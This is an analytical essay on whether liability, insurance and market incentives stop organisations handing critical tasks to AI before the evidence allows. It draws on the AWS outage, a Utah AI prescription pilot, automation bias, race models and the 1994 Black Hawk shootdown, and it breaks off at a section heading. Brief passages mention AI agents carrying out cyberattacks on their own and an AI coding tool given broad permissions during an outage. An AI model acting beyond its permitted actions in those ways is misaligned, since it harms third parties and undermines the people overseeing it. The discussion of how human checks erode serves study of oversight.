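# Whether sound incentives prevent premature delegation of critical tasks to AI

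## What premature delegation means and how the incentive claim can be tested

Organisations are handing AI systems work that trained people used to do or check, such as renewing prescriptions, repairing live computer systems and identifying aircraft on a radar screen. Mistakes in some of this work are dangerous, and organisations sometimes drop the human check before anyone has shown that the system can manage without it. Researchers disagree about why. One view is that the people who make the decision do not bear the consequences of failures, and would wait if they did.

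In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, went down during work that involved an AI coding tool. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers could make the changes without the second person's approval they would normally need. Amazon disputes the story and blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

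### Critical tasks and premature delegation

A task is critical if an undetected error in it could kill people, cause very large losses or disable a safeguard. Changing live systems at a large cloud provider probably qualifies because of what an error could do, even though the December outage did little harm.

Premature delegation means giving a system a critical task, or removing checks on it, before the evidence available at the time justifies it. Whether a delegation was premature therefore doesn't depend on how it turned out. A hospital could test a system thoroughly and still lose a patient to a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Another hospital that removed its checks without good evidence would have delegated prematurely even if nothing went wrong for years. So the outage by itself does not show that Amazon delegated too early. What people inside the company knew beforehand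 would be better evidence, but there is little of it. A senior employee told the Financial Times, in a remark quoted by The Stack, that there had been two outages and that they were "small but entirely foreseeable". But the employee was speaking after the event, when most things look foreseeable, and Amazon denies that the second outage affected its cloud business at all.

The evidence also does not have to show that a system is flawless. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives everyday examples. People hand their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who spend less time on them than they would like, because the competence is worth it. They do this without being certain of the adviser's or doctor's competence or motives. Delegating to an imperfect agent can be reasonable, depending on what is known about the imperfections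 and how good the alternative is.

Utah offers a fuller example, because the state settled some of the required evidence in advance. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot there to renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and may then send a renewal straight to the pharmacy. For the first 250 patients, however, a physician must review the prescription before it goes out. In a related pilot by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce wants physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review only afterwards.

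Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months. In 97% of cases, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. Both figures are below Legion's 98% threshold, but they are hard to interpret because part of the gap comes from physicians disagreeing with one another, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own.

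The Utah Medical Board (2026) thinks the state should never have started the pilot, arguing that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot is "a controlled test" and that a physician still reviews each refill. That is a decent answer while the reviews continue, but it would lose much of its force if the state let Doctronic drop them based on the numbers so far, whether or not a patient came to harm. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Doctronic expected in July to move soon to fully automated refills. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state had four such pilots and two health systems had signed on.

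### In the loop, on the loop, and asleep

A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and may intervene. Doctronic's physicians began in the loop. At the next stage they will review cases only in retrospect, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review 10% of them. This puts the physicians on the loop at best, because a patient may have been taking the pills for a week by the time a physician reads a sampled case.

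Keeping a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it seems because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. They report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives a hospital example, as an illustration rather than a finding, in which a radiologist works with an AI that is almost always right and by the hundredth scan is confirming its output instead of reading the image.

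A check can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If the reviewers approve everything without reading it, the organisation has delegated the task, even if its procedures require review.

### What incentives would have to do

Premature delegation has three competing explanations. The first is that decision-makers escape many of the consequences of failure, so sound incentives would prevent it. The second is that people adapt rules to their daily work in small, locally sensible steps until practice has drifted far from the written procedure. The third is that an organisation can keep a safeguard on paper, or even carry it out faithfully, without it working. Sociologists call this lasting gap decoupling.

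Incentives are sound when those who decide whether to delegate a task bear the full expected costs and benefits of delegating it. The usual obstacle is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Suppose a firm can save $1 million by dropping a human check, but doing so creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident costing $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so the check is worth keeping, and a firm that had to pay for all the damage would have no financial reason to drop it. But if the firm would pay only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss is $500,000, which is less than it saves by dropping the check.

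Now suppose the firm would pay the full cost of an accident but wrongly believes that the chance of one is one in a thousand. It puts its expected loss at $200,000 and still drops the check. Much of the argument about incentives is about this second firm. A defender of the incentive claim can reply that a company with $200 million of its own money at risk has a strong reason to find out the true odds before acting. Critics doubt that it will, and doubt even more that an organisation whose checks have been weakening unnoticed would realise there was anything to find out.

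The definition of premature delegation should also account for the benefits of delegating. A regulator who is blamed for every patient an AI harms, but gets no credit for patients who receive their medicine sooner, will tend to delegate too late, which is a different mistake from delegating prematurely.

### Whose incentives?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight in a system with several layers, from staff and management up to regulators and government. Incentives can be sound at one layer and poor at the next, so it helps to consider those of a state, a firm, a manager and an operator separately, rather than treat "the organisation" as a single decision-maker.

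Utah's commerce department says it has no interest in the financial outcomes of any company. That removes one bad motive, but it does not make the state pay for a bad refill, because Doctronic's agreement requires the company to hold the AI office and the licensing division harmless against claims arising from the pilot. Officials would still face embarrassment and angry patients if things went wrong, and they also have a shortage of doctors to address. It is unclear how these considerations balance out.

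The firm looks more exposed, since the agreement lets anyone harmed seek whatever remedy the law allows, though it is less clear how much the law allows. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but the health-law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts have yet to work out whether the company behind an AI carries the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Such insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it also means the firm doesn't bear the immediate cost of harm. The firm would bear that cost only through premiums that track the risk.

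Even when a company has a sound incentive to avoid outages, its managers may face pressures that work against it. According to Gizmodo, Amazon steered employees towards Kiro, its in-house coding assistant, over rival tools that many engineers preferred. A manager in that position might want to show heavy use of Kiro and be reluctant to require approvals that slow it down. Nobody has shown that this happened in December.

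The operator, at the lowest level, is the engineer or physician who approves the output. Checking takes this person time and attention on every case but helps only in the rare case where the machine is wrong. Blaming the operator for errors does not necessarily fix this problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, in which case the threat of punishment does not help.

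### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the incentive claim is that sound incentives are enough to prevent premature delegation. A legislature that believed this could concentrate on liability and insurance and leave firms to work out their own safeguards.

A more modest version of the claim is that sound incentives are necessary but not sufficient. On this view, no safeguard will last while the people in charge profit from removing it, but even people who bear the full consequences of delegating too early will need something else, such as training, better tests or a design that keeps reviewers attentive. The weakest version is that poor incentives are one cause among several. Some other measure might then prevent premature delegation even where incentives stay bad, and which remedy does the most good for the money remains an open question.

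People switch between these three versions of the claim without noticing. Evidence that liability makes firms more careful supports all three, but a person can accept that evidence without accepting that liability is enough to prevent premature delegation.

### What would count as evidence

The strong version of the incentive claim is the easiest to test because it fails if organisations with strong reasons for caution still delegated too early. The US Army's Patriot missile crews are an obvious test case, since they wanted to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

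Such a case counts against the claim only if the reasons for caution were visible before the accident and can be identified independently of it. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can explain away almost any failure by finding someone who stood to gain from the shortcut and concluding that the incentives were unsound. The investigator therefore has to ask who stood to lose from a failure, how much, and whether they knew it. The investigator also has to show that the evidence available at the time weighed against delegating, because an organisation that bore all the losses and was merely unlucky is not a counterexample.

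The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, meets some of these conditions for the operator. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. His own life was at stake. But he was one person, not an organisation, and other people on the road bore some of the risk, so the case is at most a hint that high stakes can fail to keep someone watching.

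Conversely, the strong version gains support if changing the stakes alone changes behaviour. An experimenter can test this by keeping the task, the AI and the instructions the same and varying only what the reviewer stands to lose. Real reforms rarely isolate the stakes in this way. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it made the visual alerts more prominent and also threatened persistently inattentive drivers with suspension from Autosteer, the automated steering feature. Only the threat of suspension changed the stakes, so if drivers had become more attentive, nobody could have said which measure was responsible. Amazon's new peer review changes who must approve an action but not who bears the consequences of a bad one, so any improvement would be evidence for the effect of procedure, not incentives.

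If a clean experiment showed that higher stakes cut the number of missed errors by half, incentives would clearly matter, but the other half would still need explaining. The strong version of the incentive claim is true only if premature delegation nearly disappears once the stakes are right.

Refuting the claim that sound incentives are necessary takes a different kind of counterexample, an organisation that had poor incentives but still held back from delegating prematurely. An interlock might produce such a case. It is a technical barrier that blocks an action until a stated condition is met, such as explicit human consent, and it works the same way whether or not the operator would suffer from a mistake. But a defender of the claim could fairly ask who had the incentive to install the interlock and leave it switched on.

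### Why disasters cannot give a rate

Much of the best evidence on premature delegation comes from accident investigations, which have the time and legal powers to reconstruct who knew what. But they are a heavily selected sample, because an investigation happens only when a delegation goes wrong badly enough for someone to pay for one. There is no report on a hospital that switched off its checks on a hunch and was lucky, or on one that considered switching them off and decided to wait.

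American road-safety regulators examined nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes and found at least 13 with one or more deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. These cases establish that such misuse happens and kills people, but they do not show how often inattentive drivers crash, because nobody counted the trips on which a driver read emails and got home safely. Similarly, a handful of well-documented disasters can refute the claim that organisations with a lot to lose never delegate too early, but they do not show whether one such organisation in five does so or one in five thousand, or how many others the fear of loss held back.

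Favourable evidence can be just as selective. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah office stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the practitioner and is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

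## The case that incentives decide when AI is given critical tasks

The idea that incentives decide when AI is given critical tasks has powerful supporters in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI is safest when its "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent thinks existing liability law would do more good than new rules. Several senators from both parties want new law, but also argue that liability would give companies more incentive to stop cyberattacks by AI agents acting on their own (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model bill, expects liability to give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before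 release". All of them assume that a company that has to pay for the damage its AI does will take care before trusting it with anything dangerous.

### Why careless delegation can be bad business

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the market already supplies much of this incentive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes for businesses to benefit from using it. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry. Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively. California suspended its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' safety records helped cause their commercial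 results. But they don't think markets are enough by themselves. Mining and meatpacking companies once competed by skimping on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this stopped when regulation made the companies bear the cost.

A handful of companies is not much evidence, and Cruise does not fit the strong version of the incentive claim well, since that version requires the fear of loss to make firms careful before an accident. Cruise faced consequences for its haste only after someone got hurt. If careless firms go out of business, the survivors will tend to be careful ones, but only after accidents have happened. Another objection, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), is that professionals such as doctors and lawyers were already using general-purpose chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. A hospital's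 incentives do little good if the hospital doesn't know what its staff have delegated.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a more careful account of the market's role and its limits. They argue that if companies and customers both knew exactly how dangerous each product was, companies would spend about the right amount on safety, because customers would pay less for riskier products and accidents would bring lawsuits and a bad reputation. AI falls short of this ideal because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may be overconfident about its safety. The harm also often falls on people who never bought the product. For example, when a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, the defendants suffer.

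### The firm as an amoral calculator

The incentive view assumes that firms are what Robert Kagan and John Scholz called "amoral calculators" in *The Criminology of the Corporation and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984). Such a firm breaks a rule whenever the profit from doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. It treats the penalty as a price and has no wish to hurt anyone. A regulator dealing with amoral calculators should act like a police officer, inspecting often and fining heavily.

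Kagan and Scholz did not think all firms were like this. Some break rules because they consider them unreasonable. Others break them out of incompetence, because their managers don't know what is going on or can't get people to comply. Heavy fines do little for an incompetent firm, which mostly needs help and advice.

Askell and colleagues also treat companies as caring only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but they regard it as a worst case because a company's other motives, such as not wanting to harm people, will generally push it towards more care. Yet sound incentives that would restrain such a company might not restrain a real one, because the imagined company is close to a best case in competence. It knows what its staff are doing and what the risks are, and it acts on that knowledge. A well-meaning firm that has lost track of its own checks could easily delegate a task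 that the imagined company would have kept.

### When a firm delegates

The calculator's decision fits on one line. The firm delegates if

B > s × p × L

where B is what it gains each year by delegating, L is the loss if delegation leads to a disaster, p is the firm's estimate of the yearly chance of that disaster, and s is the share of the loss that the firm itself would bear. The inequality assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes. If a disaster could also happen with the human check in place, p is the extra chance that comes from removing it.

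An imaginary cloud company could save $10 million a year by letting an AI change live systems without a person's approval. A serious failure would cost the company and its customers $2 billion, and based on the best available evidence, the chance of one is 1% a year.

| Share of the loss the firm bears (s) | Firm's estimate of the yearly chance (p) | Firm's expected yearly cost | What the firm does |
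|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | $6 million | Delegates |
| 100% | 1% | $20 million | Keeps the check |
| 100% | 0.3% | $6 million | Delegates |

If delegating a task to AI saves a firm $10 million and creates an expected loss of $20 million, a firm that bears 30% of the loss will delegate, because its own expected cost is only $6 million. If its share rises above half, its expected cost exceeds the savings and it will not delegate. The incentive claim is most persuasive here because nobody has to train the firm's engineers or inspect its procedures.

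But a firm that bears the whole loss and estimates the danger at 0.3% a year also delegates, for the same $6 million. The firm's share of the loss (s) and its estimate of the danger (p) matter only through their product, so underestimating the danger by a factor of three has about the same effect as bearing only a third of the loss. Firms can get p wrong for many reasons, including a long run without accidents.

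A numerical example also supports the reply that a firm with its own money at risk will try to find out the true odds. Suppose the firm thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.1%, and a thorough test would reveal which. If it bears 30% of the loss, its expected cost is either $0.6 million or $6.6 million. Both are below the $10 million it gains by delegating, so it would delegate whatever the test found and has no reason to pay for one. If it bears the whole loss, its expected cost is either $2 million or $22 million. The average is $12 million, so without the test it keeps the check. With the test, it has an even chance of learning that it can delegate and come out $8 million a year ahead, so the test is worth up to $4 million a year.

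But this only works for a firm that knows it is unsure. One that feels certain the chance is 0.3% sees nothing worth testing.

### When competitors are racing

The gain from delegating also depends on what competitors do. Suppose a rival has dropped its checks and cut its prices, so that refusing to follow would cost the cloud company another $15 million a year in lost business. This raises B to $25 million, so delegating pays even for a firm that would bear the full $20 million expected cost and knows the true odds.

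Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all held back, but each thinks it is in its own interest not to. If every company cuts its spending on safety, each ends up in about the same competitive position, with a more dangerous product. They ask why drug companies don't behave like this, given how much those companies gain by getting to market early, and suggest that regulation, liability and markets already make them bear more of the cost of failure. That is plausible, but they don't test it. Drug companies also can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, which would restrain even a company that expected to avoid the cost of failure.

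*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level x between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability x and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

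Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so that each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth x × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × x × e/µ. The expected cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

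x = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe, but the five-team race still ends in disaster 60% of the time.

Better information can make disaster more likely. With two teams at full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if everyone knows how capable both teams are, because a leader with a rival close behind can't be very cautious without losing the lead.

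A disaster would hurt these teams too, but they still cut safety because they value beating a rival. This is consistent with the incentive claim, because part of the winner's gain comes at the loser's expense. The racers' incentives therefore don't reflect the full costs and benefits of the decision, and in that sense they aren't sound. Still, a law can make firms pay for every accident and leave them with a reason to delegate too early.

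The percentages aren't forecasts. The model describes a single race to build a new technology, whereas a firm that drops a check on an existing system can often restore it. The model also assumes that coming first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues make a similar assumption, but they acknowledge evidence that later entrants to a market often do better, partly because they can learn from the leader.

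The obvious remedy for racing is for companies to agree to keep up a minimum level of safety work while competing freely on everything else. Askell and colleagues think such an agreement is more likely to hold if the companies trust one another and if a company that keeps its word loses little when others cheat. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or merging teams.

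A law can bind all competitors at once. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would let a federal AI testing centre order developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a rule like this covered both the imaginary cloud company and its rival, the rival would have to keep its checks too, and the calculation would no longer include the extra $15 million.

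### Liability

Liability raises s. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Strict liability brings s closer to 100%, and the court doesn't have to decide how much testing would have been reasonable, which is hard to judge for a technology that even its makers don't fully understand.

In the United States, it is unclear who is liable for harm done by AI agents. Courts have set few precedents, as Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, and either the developer or the business that deployed the agent could be responsible. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an agent might do something that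 would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being legally responsible. This is a problem for Bessent's position in particular, because the threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful only if the firm expects to lose.

Legislators disagree about how much liability AI developers should bear. Stanciuc describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also void contracts that oblige others to cover a frontier developer's losses, so that a developer couldn't use its bargaining power to reduce its share. California, by contrast, dropped an earlier plan to make large developers liable for critical harms and settled for penalties tied to reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A bill introduced in Illinois,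 the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would protect developers from liability if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The draft SAFE AI Act contains the most ambitious liability clause now before Congress. The clause would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, the kind of harm that markets handle worst. The Act's sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As of 4 December 2026, however, the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

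The clause applies to developers, but often a customer, such as a hospital or a cloud company, decides to drop the human check. A developer that expects to pay for accidents might charge more for unsupervised use or forbid it by contract, which would pass the incentive on to the customer. Or the customer might take less care, knowing that the developer would pay for any accidents.

### Insurance and fines

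Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill. For the cloud company, a premium that covered the expected loss would be 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, which is twice what the company would save. If insurance is compulsory, the insurer also makes its own estimate of p. A company that believes p is 0.3% would still be billed $20 million for removing the check if the insurer puts p at 1%, so it keeps the check in place. Insurance can therefore correct for a company's mistaken estimate of p as well as for its bearing too little of the loss.

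This works only if the insurer knows more than the firm, which is doubtful for new AI systems with a short accident record. The premium also has to track the risk, so that a firm pays less if it keeps its human reviewer.

A regulator can fine a firm for dropping a required check before any disaster occurs. The fine adds a term to the inequality, so the firm delegates only if B > s × p × L + d × F, where F is the fine and d is the chance of getting caught. Without a fine, the firm that bears 30% of the loss gains $4 million a year by delegating. If it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $8 million to deter it. The same fine would deter the firm that bears the whole loss but estimates the danger at 0.3%, since it also gains $4 million a year by delegating. The regulator has in effect replaced the firm's estimate of the danger with its own. Askell and colleagues caution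 that a regulator who can't assess the risk may be too strict or too lenient.

Real fines are much smaller than this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's office when she signed the Act in December 2025. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The fines also penalise failing to publish or report, and a company could do both while removing human checks from critical tasks. The Act may help more through its incident reports, which would give customers, insurers and courts a better idea of p.

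### Liability when users trust the machine too much

Liability may not make people careful if they don't see the danger. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models liability when the user of an AI has automation bias. In the model, a manufacturer decides how accurate to make an AI and sells its predictions to a user, who might be a doctor considering a risky treatment. The AI predicts whether the patient has the disease. The doctor can then put effort into finding out whether the treatment would help this particular patient, and goes ahead only if the AI's prediction favours treatment and the doctor has found no reason against it. A wrong decision harms a third party, and the law divides the damages between the manufacturer and the user.

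If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best liability rule is to make the user pay for all the harm the AI's errors cause, because this leads both the user and the manufacturer to act well. The user does as much checking as is worthwhile. The manufacturer chooses the right level of accuracy, even though it never pays damages, because users who expect to pay for errors will pay more for an AI that makes fewer of them.

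The result fails when users overestimate the AI. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the user believes it is right 99% of the time. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, which the user puts at 1% instead of 5%. So a user who would pay for all the damage checks only as hard as a user who knows the AI's true accuracy and would pay for a fifth of the damage. The same four-point overestimate would hardly matter with a less accurate AI. If the AI were right 70% of the time and the user believed 74%, the user would put the chance of error at 26% instead of 30%.

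Biased users check an AI of any given accuracy too little, however the law divides liability between them and the manufacturer. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can still help, but only indirectly. The direct effect is that users check even less, because they have less to lose. But users who overvalue each improvement in accuracy will overpay for it, which leads the manufacturer to make the AI more accurate than is worth the cost. Manufacturer liability reduces this excess accuracy, and users check a less accurate AI more carefully. Whether this makes up for the direct effect depends on how wrong users' beliefs are and how those beliefs change as the AI improves, and a legislature is unlikely to know either.

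The model is theoretical, with a single manufacturer and no data, and it doesn't cover other remedies such as paying individual reviewers for the errors they catch. But it shows, using the economists' own assumptions, that full liability isn't enough once users misjudge the risk. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist has no reason to correct users' beliefs, though a company with competitors might want to tell customers the truth about its rivals' products.

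### Losses larger than the firm

A more familiar objection is that a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose the cloud company is worth $400 million. Even if the law makes it liable for the whole $2 billion, it can pay only a fifth, so s is effectively 20%. Its expected cost is then $4 million a year, so it delegates. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies, too, may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if their losses are limited to what they can pay. The largest AI companies can pay for much bigger accidents than a start-up can, but they might also cause bigger ones.

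The usual remedy when people can't pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance, which works until the losses exceed what insurers can pay. Another is to make a richer party liable for the rest. The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, whose work Obidzinski and Oytana discuss, found that if the user of a product can't pay for the harm it does to others, it may be best to make the manufacturer share the liability. This would help if a small clinic misused a large company's model, but not if the loss were more than the company could pay.

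Weil proposes a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the risked catastrophe that the firm could not have paid for. In the example, that part is $1.6 billion. If smaller accidents with the same cause are ten times as common as the disaster, adding $160 million to the damages for each one raises the firm's expected cost by $16 million a year, back to $20 million, so the firm keeps the check. This works only if the smaller accidents happen first and courts can tell which of them were near-catastrophes.

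The last reply is to require safety measures in advance rather than rely on liability after an accident. Askell and colleagues think this may work better if AI advances in sudden leaps, because an accident could then be too large, or come too soon, for the courts to deal with. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would not be tempted by the $10 million saving, but would still need to estimate p, and might know less about the system than the firm that built it.

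## The case that practice drifts from rules: the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

To estimate the danger of removing a check, a firm, insurer or regulator needs to know which other checks people still carry out. The commanders of an American-led military operation in northern Iraq misjudged this in 1994. On 14 April, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The operation had rules meant to prevent such accidents, and several people who could have prevented this one were on duty. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, blames what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

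Much of the public evidence comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO interviewed more than 160 people, including the two F-15 pilots, and checked the work of the Air Force's accident board. The Defense Department did not let GAO question the officers who ran the disciplinary inquiries.

### The shootdown

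Operation Provide Comfort began in 1991 to protect the Kurds of northern Iraq from their government. The United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel and patrolled this no-fly zone with fighters. Army helicopters flew in the same airspace, carrying people and supplies to a base at Zakhu and visiting Kurdish villages. An AWACS, a large radar plane, circled over Turkey. Its crew had to track friendly aircraft, identify unknown ones and warn of threats.

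On 14 April the two Black Hawks left Zakhu for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone, with American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser on board. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters had set off. Two F-15s then arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights came in. Their pilots didn't know any friendly aircraft had gone in ahead of them.

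The lead pilot's radar picked up a slow, low-flying object. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the pilot reported it to the AWACS, whose controllers replied that they had no radar contact there. When the pilot reported it again, a controller said he now had a contact at that spot but did not mention that it might be friendly.

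The pilots could not identify the aircraft electronically, so the rules required them to identify it by sight. Each made one pass. The lead pilot told GAO that his look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds", and the wingman, who was farther away, said his lasted between two and three. The accident board thought it unlikely that they could have made out the helicopters' markings at those speeds, heights and distances. The Black Hawks also had extra fuel tanks mounted on wings, which made them look more like Hinds, the armed Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew.

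The lead pilot decided that they were Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said this meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not identified them, and he didn't tell the lead pilot that. The lead pilot shot down the rear helicopter with one missile and told the wingman to shoot down the other, which he did. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass."

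### Why the electronic identification failed

Military aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio challenges from friendly aircraft. These challenges come in several kinds, called modes. For Mode I, the operation used one code inside the no-fly zone and another outside it, and the Black Hawks still had the outside code. The president of the accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s got no Mode I reply.

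GAO found that he was mistaken. An Air Force task force had determined that the settings the lead pilot described should have displayed a reply on some of his attempts, whatever code the helicopters were using. Nobody has explained why they didn't. The AWACS was receiving replies from the same helicopters, including continuously for two minutes shortly before the shootdown.

Mode IV was a secure signal that identified friendly aircraft with high confidence. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first Mode IV challenge had produced a friendly reply. Nine days later he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and that he attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. The equipment may therefore have briefly identified the helicopters as friendly before he saw them.

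The wrong Mode I code probably didn't cause the accident by itself, but it is a good example of practice departing from a rule. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the code meant for outside the zone while flying inside it, and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong.

### One airspace, two services

The Army and the Air Force both flew in the no-fly zone but exchanged little information about it. The Air Force issued a daily flight schedule, but Army helicopter missions changed at short notice, so the schedule listed them "as required" instead of giving times. The rules also barred anyone from entering the zone before the fighters had searched it. Leveson and colleagues report that commanders had made an exception for the helicopters, which often went to Zakhu, and that nobody had told the fighter pilots.

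The helicopters and the F-15s also couldn't talk to each other by radio. The helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft travelling to the zone, while the F-15s switched to another on entering it. Even on a shared frequency, the F-15s used an anti-jamming mode that the helicopters' radios lacked. The F-15 pilots had instructions to turn this mode off when talking to certain aircraft with older radios, but the list left out Black Hawks. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. The helicopters got new radios after the accident.

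The general in charge of the task force believed the two services were coordinating well. He flew F-16s himself and had seen helicopter schedules at the F-16 pilots' briefings, so he assumed every squadron got them. But the head of that F-16 squadron had obtained the schedules on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which never flew such missions, had not done the same.

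The general also flew regularly as a passenger in the Army's helicopters and came away thinking that the AWACS was tracking them properly. Every uneventful flight suggested to him that the tracking worked, and he didn't find out that it was failing even though his own life depended on it. This counts against the strong version of the incentive claim.

### The officer who could have stopped it

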